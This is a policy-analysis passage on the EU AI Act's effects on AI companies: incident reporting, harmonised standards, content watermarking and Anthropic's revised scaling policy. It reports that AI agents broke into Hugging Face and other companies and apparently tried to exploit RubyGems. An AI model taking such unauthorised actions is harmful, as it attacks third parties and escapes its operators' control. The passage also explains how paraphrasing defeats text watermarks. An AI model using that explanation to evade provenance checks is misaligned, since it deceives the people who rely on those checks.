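Accounts differ on how the EU found out. On 31 July, a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a similar incident, had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. But the European lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from "a company blog post", Gao reported.

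The official was better placed to know, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also states that OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI may have told the office after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July but before its own announcement on 21 July, and Benifei may not have known about a confidential report.

The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI therefore had until 21 July if it learned this on 16 July, or until 26 July if it learned only on 21 July. Outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline without knowing when it discovered its models' role and when it contacted the office.

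Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act, but they warn that future ones may not be. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe (Digital SME Alliance, *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*). If an incident involved only unreleased models, a company would have a stronger argument that the research exemption applies. The Code is broader because its commitment on serious incidents covers a model's whole lifecycle, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

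OpenAI's report to a European regulator is good evidence that the Act changed conduct, because no American law required it. OpenAI also made the report before the office could impose fines. But OpenAI may have had little to lose by reporting, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and OpenAI's role might well have come out anyway.

OpenAI did not formally report two less prominent incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, independent security researchers said in September that in May the agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case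 but had received no official report.

The Act requires companies to report only "serious" incidents, and doesn't make entirely clear how serious they must be. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI was interpreting this duty narrowly. If so, the company was using the legal uncertainty to decide for itself which incidents to report, much as the theory of legal endogeneity would predict. But here the AI Office can reject the company's interpretation, and it had already warned companies that month to take incident reporting seriously.

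In mid-September OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected model behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The Commission's warning may have contributed, but the company was also under pressure from the security researchers' findings and from current and former AI company employees who had publicly raised concerns. California's frontier AI law also requires incident reports.

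After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks and tightened its monitoring, according to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports. A pause is a hard change to make, but this one isn't strong evidence of the Act's influence. The summary attributes it to the incident, and a company whose models had just attacked another firm had reason enough to stop without any law.

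### Training-data summaries and EU representatives

Some of the new paperwork is hard to explain without the Act. According to OpenAI's help page on the AI Act, the company publishes training-data summaries under Article 53. The page also links to a form that European customers can use to request model documentation and that anyone can use to complain about OpenAI's compliance with the Code's copyright chapter.

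The Act's effect on the summaries themselves is less certain, because California has also required developers to publish information about their training data since January 2026. Euractiv reported in August that many AI companies had given only brief information or none at all. Some of the missing summaries may be lawful, since companies have until August 2027 to publish them for models released before August 2025. Newer models don't have that extra time, and the AI Office's requests suggest that the duty alone did not persuade every company to comply.

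Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before they sell a model in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documentation available for the AI Office and answers its questions. Mätzler confirms that some providers have appointed one, but doesn't name them. The Act is the only reason for these appointments. They make a foreign company easier to supervise, but don't require it to test or build its models differently.

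### Tests and outside evaluators

Model Reports would be the best evidence of whether companies test differently, but they are largely confidential, so outsiders have to rely mainly on companies' own system cards. Outsiders also depend on companies' own accounts of incidents. The Digital SME Alliance observed that almost everything known about the Hugging Face intrusion came from OpenAI, although Hugging Face had detected it independently.

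Outside testing began before the Act's duties applied. The system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, from April 2025, included tests by METR and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. The card for GPT-5, published five days after the duties began to apply that August, also included tests by both. The later tests alone are therefore not evidence that the Act led OpenAI to adopt outside testing.

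Google's work on manipulation is a better candidate for a new test. The safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, published in November 2025, included test results on harmful manipulation, a risk that Google had added to its framework two months earlier. Either the Code or Google's own research could explain both the testing and the change to the framework.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release, DW reported. If an American company now tests its models more thoroughly before launch, it may be preparing for those reviews as much as for the AI Office.

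The AI Office could eventually supply better evidence. It can test models itself, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. But it keeps what it receives confidential, and the draft rules described by Rijo would let companies under investigation see the case file only through outside advisers. The public may learn little about a case until the Commission publishes a decision.

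### Models delayed or withheld in Europe

Companies have several times launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere, or not launched them there at all. The companies and regulators involved mostly cited laws other than the AI Act as the reason.

| Product | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after Google opened it to about 180 countries | Privacy: Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information first |
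| Meta AI assistant | Meta paused the European launch in June 2024 and began it in March 2025 | Privacy: the Irish regulator objected to training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Competition: Apple cited the Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold them from the EU | Meta cited unpredictable European regulation |

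Only Meta's explanation for Llama is broad enough to cover the AI Act, and press reports at the time linked that decision mainly to data protection law. The stated reasons may also be incomplete, because Apple and Meta were both in dispute with the Commission over other digital rules and had an interest in showing Europeans what they were missing because of regulation.

All four delays began before August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models started to apply. They are evidence that European law can affect when a product launches, but they cannot show the AI Act's effect since then. Better evidence would be a model released after that date in the United States but not in Europe, with documents showing that the company was still working on its Model Report or had failed to meet a requirement of the Code.

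OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, which launched in July 2026, for a different reason. The US government had asked it to, according to DW. The Code does not require companies to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, although some had feared it would lead to that.

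## Did the rules on high-risk systems and AI-generated content develop the same way?

The rules on AI-generated content developed much like the safety rules. Companies already had working tools when independent experts wrote a code that closely matched them. The law also led OpenAI to release a technology it had held back for years. The rules on high-risk systems developed differently. A private committee with an industry majority was supposed to write the details, but it missed its deadline, and lawmakers postponed the duties before most companies had to comply.

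### How harmonised standards work

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. Article 9, for example, requires providers to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level but does not define that level. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that supply the missing detail on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards.

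A working group drafts each standard, often from texts its members bring. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone from a member country can comment, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The group deals with the comments, and the national standards bodies vote. If the Commission accepts the result, companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to comply, while others have to show that their own method is good enough.

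The EU has long used such standards for products like toys and medical devices. The AI Act also relies on them to protect fundamental rights, which are harder to turn into a technical specification. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who had long taken part in standard-setting. He warned that a company could follow every prescribed step for detecting bias and still sell a system that discriminates.

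### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, but Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 apparent members by searching LinkedIn and other public pages.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together accounted for 55 per cent of the members. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four employees among the members.

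The count is incomplete. The Commission put the membership at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* puts it at over 300. If there were 200 members, the 78 people identified from corporations and consultancies would show only that industry made up at least 39 per cent. Consultants also have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, so the search may have overrepresented them. But the Commission told the campaigners that industry was in the majority, and it considered this useful because the standards are highly technical.

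A multinational can also have more influence than its number of committee members suggests, because it can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office, and those bodies cast the votes. One anonymous expert recalled hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Trade unions and consumer groups with official status can join the discussions but cannot vote.

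Shrishak also said that company practice gets into a standard during drafting. Drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so "those who already have a policy can set the frame".

The best-documented attempt to do this concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The Microsoft employee who had edited it also became JTC 21's editor for the same subject. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large American technology companies pushed for the EU to adopt the standard. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, objected that it covers an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The Commission added that it deals with risks to the organisation, not risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 eventually agreed to use the text as a starting point, going through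 it line by line and departing from it where necessary.

Outsiders have few ways to check such accounts. The European Commission pointed out in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is part of CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct. The same code forbids participants to reveal who else attended a meeting. In September 2025, after a complaint from the campaigners, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's handling of the standards, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025).

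### From late standards to postponed duties

The Commission had wanted the standards by the end of April 2025, but JTC 21 missed that deadline by a wide margin. In April, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) argued in *Making digital regulation work* that companies need at least 12 months to implement finished standards. Kilian sat on the board of the German AI Association and ran a firm that tests AI systems. The association's members would benefit from a delay, but his firm would probably gain from companies having to comply.

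In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models for two years. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's economic agenda, also called for a halt to the high-risk rules.

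The Commission changed its position on 19 November, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have started the high-risk duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available. It also set two final dates by which the duties would start even without that confirmation. Parliament and the Council removed the confirmation step and kept the final dates.

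| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to ETUC, JTC 21 was still working to a new delivery calendar in December 2025, eight months before the first duties were due to start. If Kilian and colleagues were right about the 12 months, companies had already run out of time. Gao reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 national governments had told the Commission which authority would be the point of contact for supervision.

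Which duties the Omnibus postponed also fits the practical explanation. Companies had also asked for a pause on the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties do not depend on JTC 21's standards, and the Omnibus did not change their dates. If lobbying alone had decided the delays, the richest companies would probably have got more of what they asked for.

But lawmakers could have kept the original dates even though the standards were late. Companies can comply without them, and the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Choosing a delay instead was a political decision, made after industry, several governments and Draghi had all argued for one. The final version also weakened the practical justification for the delay, because the duties will not start earlier if the standards are finished early. The missing standards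 made some delay reasonable, but industry pressure probably helped make it the preferred solution.

Companies may also have contributed to the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 held up the work on quality management by more than a year, and some of its interviewees suspected that large technology companies wanted such delays. No document confirms that suspicion. The companies could instead have preferred one international standard to a separate European one, which would have caused the same delay.

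### How C2PA and SynthID work

Companies began developing ways to label AI-generated content before the Commission proposed the Act. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021 to write an open standard for recording where a file came from. Google DeepMind launched SynthID, an invisible watermark, in August 2023.

C2PA attaches signed metadata to a file. The program that makes an image records what it did, calculates a short code from the image's contents and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, and if someone later alters the image, the code no longer matches. But a screenshot creates a new file without the metadata, and many platforms remove metadata when people upload pictures.

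SynthID puts the signal into the content itself. In an image, it changes pixels in a pattern that is invisible to people but detectable by software. The pattern can survive a screenshot, though heavy cropping or compression may destroy it. It carries much less information than C2PA metadata.

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, since text has no pixels to alter. In a simplified version of SynthID's method, the model draws two candidates for each next word. A secret key and the four preceding words determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1, and the model chooses the one with the higher score. Ordinary text averages 0.5 per word. When the two candidates are different words, the chosen one scores 1 three times out of four, which raises the average for those words to 0.75.

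Suppose a passage has 200 words and half of them offered a real choice:

Expected score without a watermark = 200 × 0.5 = 100

Expected score with a watermark = 100 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.75 = 125

A detector that flags scores of 117 or more would wrongly flag about 1 per cent of ordinary passages and catch about 90 per cent of watermarked ones. If someone replaces a quarter of the words in a watermarked passage at random, only 0.75^5, or 24 per cent, of the individual scores are unchanged, because each depends on five words. The expected total falls to about 106, and the detector catches roughly one passage in 15. Factual answers and computer code are also hard to mark, because they leave the model few words to choose between.

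### From the White House to Article 50

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated audio and images. They also promised tools for checking whether content came from their systems. They did not make this promise for text.

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required people who published deepfakes to disclose them, but it did not require markings to be built into a system's output. Article 50 of the final Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and some published text.

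The companies' promises to the White House came five months before the deal on the Act, so they could have influenced Article 50. So could China's rules, which had required technical marks on synthetic content since January 2023, and Parliament's earlier vote for some disclosure by generative models. The companies had at least shown that marking was possible. Article 50 also covers text, but that is unlikely to have come from the promises, because the companies had left text out.

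### The content transparency Code

Article 50, like the safety rules, left the details to a voluntary code. According to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), six independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 180 stakeholders. The European Commission lists AI providers, developers of marking tools, academics and civil society groups among the participants. The first draft appeared in December 2025, the second in March 2026 and the final text on 10 June.

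The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) normally requires images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs to be marked with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short passages don't need one. Providers must also offer a free detection tool and, by 2 February 2027, make their detectors work together so that people do not have to try each company's tool in turn.

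The Code's metadata and watermark layers correspond to C2PA and SynthID, though it names neither. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, wrote that C2PA is the only technology that meets the metadata criteria. Companies can meet the watermark rule with any method that performs well enough. Google still stood to gain from this rule, because its SynthID was a finished product that other companies could adopt. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, wrote that the Code aligned with Google's existing work on both tools. Massin also named Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners.

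OpenAI had a similar position. It joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, and its *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company contributed to the Code "alongside hundreds of other stakeholders" but does not identify any measure as OpenAI's own. The Code clearly depends on tools that companies had built, but it is unclear who argued for which wording.

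Two requirements became weaker during drafting. CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content* reported that the first draft called for model developers to build in markings for the companies using their models, and for fingerprinting or logging "where necessary". The final Code only encourages built-in markings and makes fingerprinting and logging optional. Model developers stood to benefit from both changes, but the drafters also had legal and practical reasons for them. Article 50 places the marking duty on system providers rather than model providers, and logging people's output raises privacy problems.

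Most of the best-known developers signed. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories in November, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta also signed, although it had refused to sign the Code for general-purpose models. Amazon and xAI were not on the list.

### Did OpenAI adopt SynthID because of the law?

OpenAI had attached C2PA metadata to images since 2024. On 19 May 2026 it announced that it would add SynthID watermarks, and it extended them to audio on 31 July, two days before Article 50 began to apply.

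The timing suggests the law influenced OpenAI. By May, both drafts of the Code had appeared, and the first already combined metadata with an imperceptible watermark. OpenAI arrived at the same combination less than eleven weeks before the duty started. Its customer guidance on the AI Act now describes both tools.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gave a different reason: metadata can disappear, and a watermark makes the information more resilient. This is true, and OpenAI had already used watermarks in its Sora video and Voice Engine products. The May announcement did not mention the Act. California had also passed a law, due to apply from the same day as Article 50, requiring large providers to put hidden markings in AI-generated images, video and audio.

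The law therefore probably affected when OpenAI added a second layer, but the documents don't prove it, and California's law could have had the same effect. Neither law explains why OpenAI chose Google's watermark over another one.

### The watermark OpenAI had held back

The evidence is much stronger for text. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year. The company was divided over releasing it, partly because some users said they would use ChatGPT less if it did.

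On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced text watermarking "in response to the EU AI Act" (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, 2026). It built its own method, textGrain, which it says gives it more control than SynthID over the balance between detection and variety in the model's answers. The Act is by far the best explanation for the change, because watermarking text carried a commercial risk, OpenAI had resisted it, and neither the White House promises nor California's law covers text.

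OpenAI's text watermark is not very robust. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but only 17 per cent after a quarter of the words are changed. According to OpenAI's help page, detection in a separate test of the EU's 24 official languages ranged from 42 per cent for Romanian to 69 per cent for Spanish before the company strengthened the signal.

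Such error rates matter if people use the result as proof. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by ChatGPT. At the reported rates, the detector would correctly flag 80 of those and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900. If the students using ChatGPT had changed a quarter of the words, it would flag only 17 of their essays, and about a third of the flagged essays would be human-written. The Code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts for this reason, and OpenAI gives access only to approved researchers and similar institutions.

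OpenAI applies ChatGPT's text watermark only in the EU, though business customers elsewhere can turn it on for products they build with OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) also gives the AI Act as the reason for its watermark, but Anthropic is applying its version of SynthID worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. This worldwide use fits Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect. However, OpenAI's choice shows that a regional limit is possible, and Anthropic is still looking at other approaches.

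Google had less to change, because it already put SynthID in most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video, Information Age reported.

### Comparison with the safety rules

| | Model safety | High-risk systems | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice before the detailed rules | Companies' safety frameworks | International management standards, some edited by company employees | C2PA and SynthID |
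| Who wrote the detail | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | JTC 21, which has an industry majority | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others |
| What companies did afterwards | Published compliance frameworks and reported an incident; little evidence of new tests | Most duties have not started | Added text watermarks and a second marking for images |

Companies had the most formal power over the high-risk standards, but their clearest gain there was extra time. They had less control over the two codes, which independent experts wrote, yet more of their existing practice ended up in the text. One reason may be that the experts worked quickly, finishing the safety Code in about ten months and the content Code in about seven, which gave them good reason to use what already worked. By contrast, JTC 21 had been working on the Commission's request for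 more than two years when the Commission proposed the delay.

The content rules also provide the clearest case of a company changing its product because of the Act. OpenAI already had the technology to mark text as AI-generated but had chosen not to release it, so the law only had to change that decision. No comparable case is known for safety testing, where much of the evidence is in confidential reports to the AI Office.

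Both codes leave companies considerable room to judge themselves. Signatories to the safety Code set their own risk tiers, and signatories to the content Code test their watermarks against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Under the content Code, watermarks should resist paraphrasing, but there is no minimum detection rate, so it is unclear whether a rate of 17 per cent is good enough.

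## Does binding law strengthen voluntary commitments or replace them?

A binding law can strengthen companies' voluntary promises. A regulator can check whether companies keep their promises, and a careful company has less reason to fear that rivals will gain by doing less. But companies may treat the legal minimum as enough and drop their more ambitious promises.

So far, there is more evidence that the law preserves a minimum than that it leads companies to do less beyond that minimum. Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise in February 2026, but its stated reason was that one company cannot keep the overall risk low while its competitors continue developing AI.

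### How well companies kept their promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks 16 companies against the eight promises they had made to the US government. Fifteen had signed in 2023 and Apple in 2024. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored each of the 480 answers separately. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

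The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. The overall average therefore understates how well the leading developers did, and the Code's safety chapter mainly concerns those developers.

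The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because no company scored above 66.7 per cent, and the average would be about 21 per cent even if the other five companies had all scored that high.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information on only one of the eight subjects, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so some may have kept promises without getting credit. Other scores were generous. Companies that made no image or audio models automatically passed the questions on watermarking, which helped that promise reach the highest average, 92 per cent.

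The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before they signed. For example, every company passed the question on reporting its models' capabilities, but that information also helps sell the models. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them and require companies to report publicly on their progress, for instance after six months.

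The Code meets the first recommendation better than the second, because it sets specific measures and deadlines but companies send most of the evidence to the AI Office in confidence. The law has therefore helped the regulator check companies' promises much more than it has helped the public do so.

The White House commitments were set up from the start to be replaced by law. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

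### Why OpenAI and Anthropic keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't turn their voluntary frameworks into legal documents. Each published a separate compliance framework and kept the older policy.

| | Voluntary framework | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Manage the risks the company considers most serious | Meet legal duties in California and the EU |
| Definition of severe risk | The company's own | Has to satisfy the law |
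| Changes | The company decides | The company decides, but has to keep meeting the law and inform the AI Office |
| Cost of a breach | Mainly criticism and internal consequences | Possible fines and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

OpenAI designed its compliance framework to meet "baseline legal requirements". The company's older Preparedness Framework can define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on how much compute a model used. OpenAI calls it "the foundation" of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic similarly describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

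"Beyond" can be misleading, because Anthropic's voluntary policy covers fewer kinds of risk than its compliance framework, though the policy demands more in other ways. For example, Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, whereas the Code lets companies give their Model Reports only to the regulator.

Keeping two documents lets a company try out a new safety measure without making it a legal duty, so its lawyers have less reason to object. But the company can later drop the measure just as freely.

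Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. According to Anthropic, the 29 April version let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

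A company can also rewrite its compliance framework, but under the Code it must explain the change to the AI Office and keep the framework state of the art.

Anthropic's record shows how few consequences a breach of a voluntary policy can have. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests to six months. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which may be true, but it didn't need anyone outside the company to approve the change. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, because outsiders would probably not have discovered a three-day delay.

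A signatory that missed the Code's six-month deadline for updating a Model Report could be fined if doing so also breached the Act, and California can penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. These penalties are still largely theoretical, since the Commission had not fined any model provider by early December 2026.

The law has nevertheless strengthened at least one earlier promise. OpenAI's compliance framework states that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. OpenAI had made a similar promise voluntarily in 2023. Breaking the framework's promise could now have legal consequences, although OpenAI still has wide discretion to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

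### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved several former promises into the second group.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | No general promise to pause |
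| Security against theft by governments | Expected at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Outlined for two levels ahead | Specified for the next level only |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Kept |
| Reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some models used only internally |
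| Goals for safety work | No regular public list | A published roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic's old promise to pause was never absolute. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

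Version 3.0 still includes a promise to delay, but a narrower one. It applies to models that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and a competitor with such a model lacks strong safeguards, which is when commercial pressure to release would probably be greatest.

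### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, capability thresholds had proved harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time one ends.

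Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain test results were weak evidence that action was needed.

The third reason was that a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND, which says its highest security level for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

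These problems led to Anthropic's central argument that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has some force, but every leading company could use it to justify continuing. It also depends on Anthropic's view that its presence among the leading developers makes the world safer.

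Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause.

### What critics thought

Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, were at first rather negative about the new policy. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have attracted more public scrutiny than publishing a report that admits to high risk and defends the release anyway. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

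Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model above the very high research threshold and has had important information removed from its public version. Anthropic had already said that no well-established organisations existed to do such reviews, but Williams and Freund thought the company could do more to help create them.

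Their view became more positive as they studied the policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the reports on internal models, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

Chris Painter of METR, who read an early draft, told TIME that the change reflected Anthropic's belief that it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities (relayed by Slashdot, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

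### Did the EU rules cause the change?

The documents do not show that these laws led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. Anthropic's announcement mentions the EU's codes of practice only as rules that its policy had helped inform, and as duties it meets through documents such as its compliance framework. The policy mentions California's law but not the AI Act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it since February 2025, when the EU's Code was still in draft and seven months before California enacted its law.

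Two changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy are consistent with the law having replaced part of it. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological threats from the policy two months after publishing a compliance framework that covers them. It also stopped outlining safeguards two levels ahead, and the Code requires only one tier that a model has not yet reached. But Anthropic said it made this change because detailed lists for future models were too rigid. It gave no reason for removing the nuclear and radiological threats, and Williams and Freund suggested that it might now consider them less likely to cause a catastrophe.

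The law may also have encouraged the addition of Risk Reports. Williams and Freund note that these new reports contain much the same information as the reports companies must give to regulators in California and the EU. Preparing one report makes the other less work. However, Anthropic had already published a report on its safeguards in May 2025, before either set of duties applied.

In December 2025 Anthropic praised California's law for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it publicly dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic kept the practices the law required, such as publishing a framework and reporting on new models, but the law did not require developers to pause.

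Under a similar rule in the Code, signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic signed the Code, so removing the promise from its voluntary policy did not free it from that rule. This is the best evidence that law can preserve a commitment after a company drops its own version. How much the rule protects will depend on whether the AI Office challenges companies' judgments about acceptable risk.

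The EU's rules also only partly solve the problem Anthropic described. They apply to every provider that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, including Anthropic's main American competitors. But they do not bind developers that stay out of the European market, and companies that sell there can set different thresholds. Anthropic's policy states that the best solution would probably be for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. By that reasoning, as Williams and Freund argue, the company should campaign harder for stronger regulation.

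### How company practice feeds back into the Code

The Code requires signatories to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", so their duties can grow without changes to the text. According to its recitals, reducing risk will often require the most advanced methods available, but a company may use a less advanced one if that is enough to rule out the risk conclusively.

Under another recital, if a company can show that an alternative method is at least as safe and more efficient, the method should count as an advance in the state of the art and merits "consideration for wider adoption". The recital does not specify who decides this or when competitors have to adopt the method.

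Suppose one company develops a filter that blocks far more requests for help with biological weapons than any other, and demonstrates the results. Its competitors should then consider the filter when they next assess their frameworks, which they must do at least once a year. They could adopt it, develop something equally good, or show that their models cannot provide such help. A competitor that did none of these would have trouble calling its framework state of the art.

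Anthropic reports that some other companies have already voluntarily introduced filters like the ones it activated in May 2025. The Code could extend this practice to companies that would not otherwise adopt it.

Secrecy could keep better methods from spreading, however. The AI Office sees each company's unredacted framework but has to protect trade secrets, so it may know of a better method that it cannot describe to competitors. The Code encourages companies to share their testing methods but doesn't require a leading company to disclose its best ones.

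Companies could also all lower their standards without agreeing to do so, because each could cite the others as evidence that doing less was normal. The effect on their legal duties would depend on how the AI Office measures the state of the art.

The numbers in this example are invented. Five companies have experts test each new model for dangerous abilities, and the testing is better when it lasts more days.

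| Situation | Days of testing at each company | Middle company | Best company now | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 20, 20, 30, 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| The leader improves | 10, 20, 20, 30, 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
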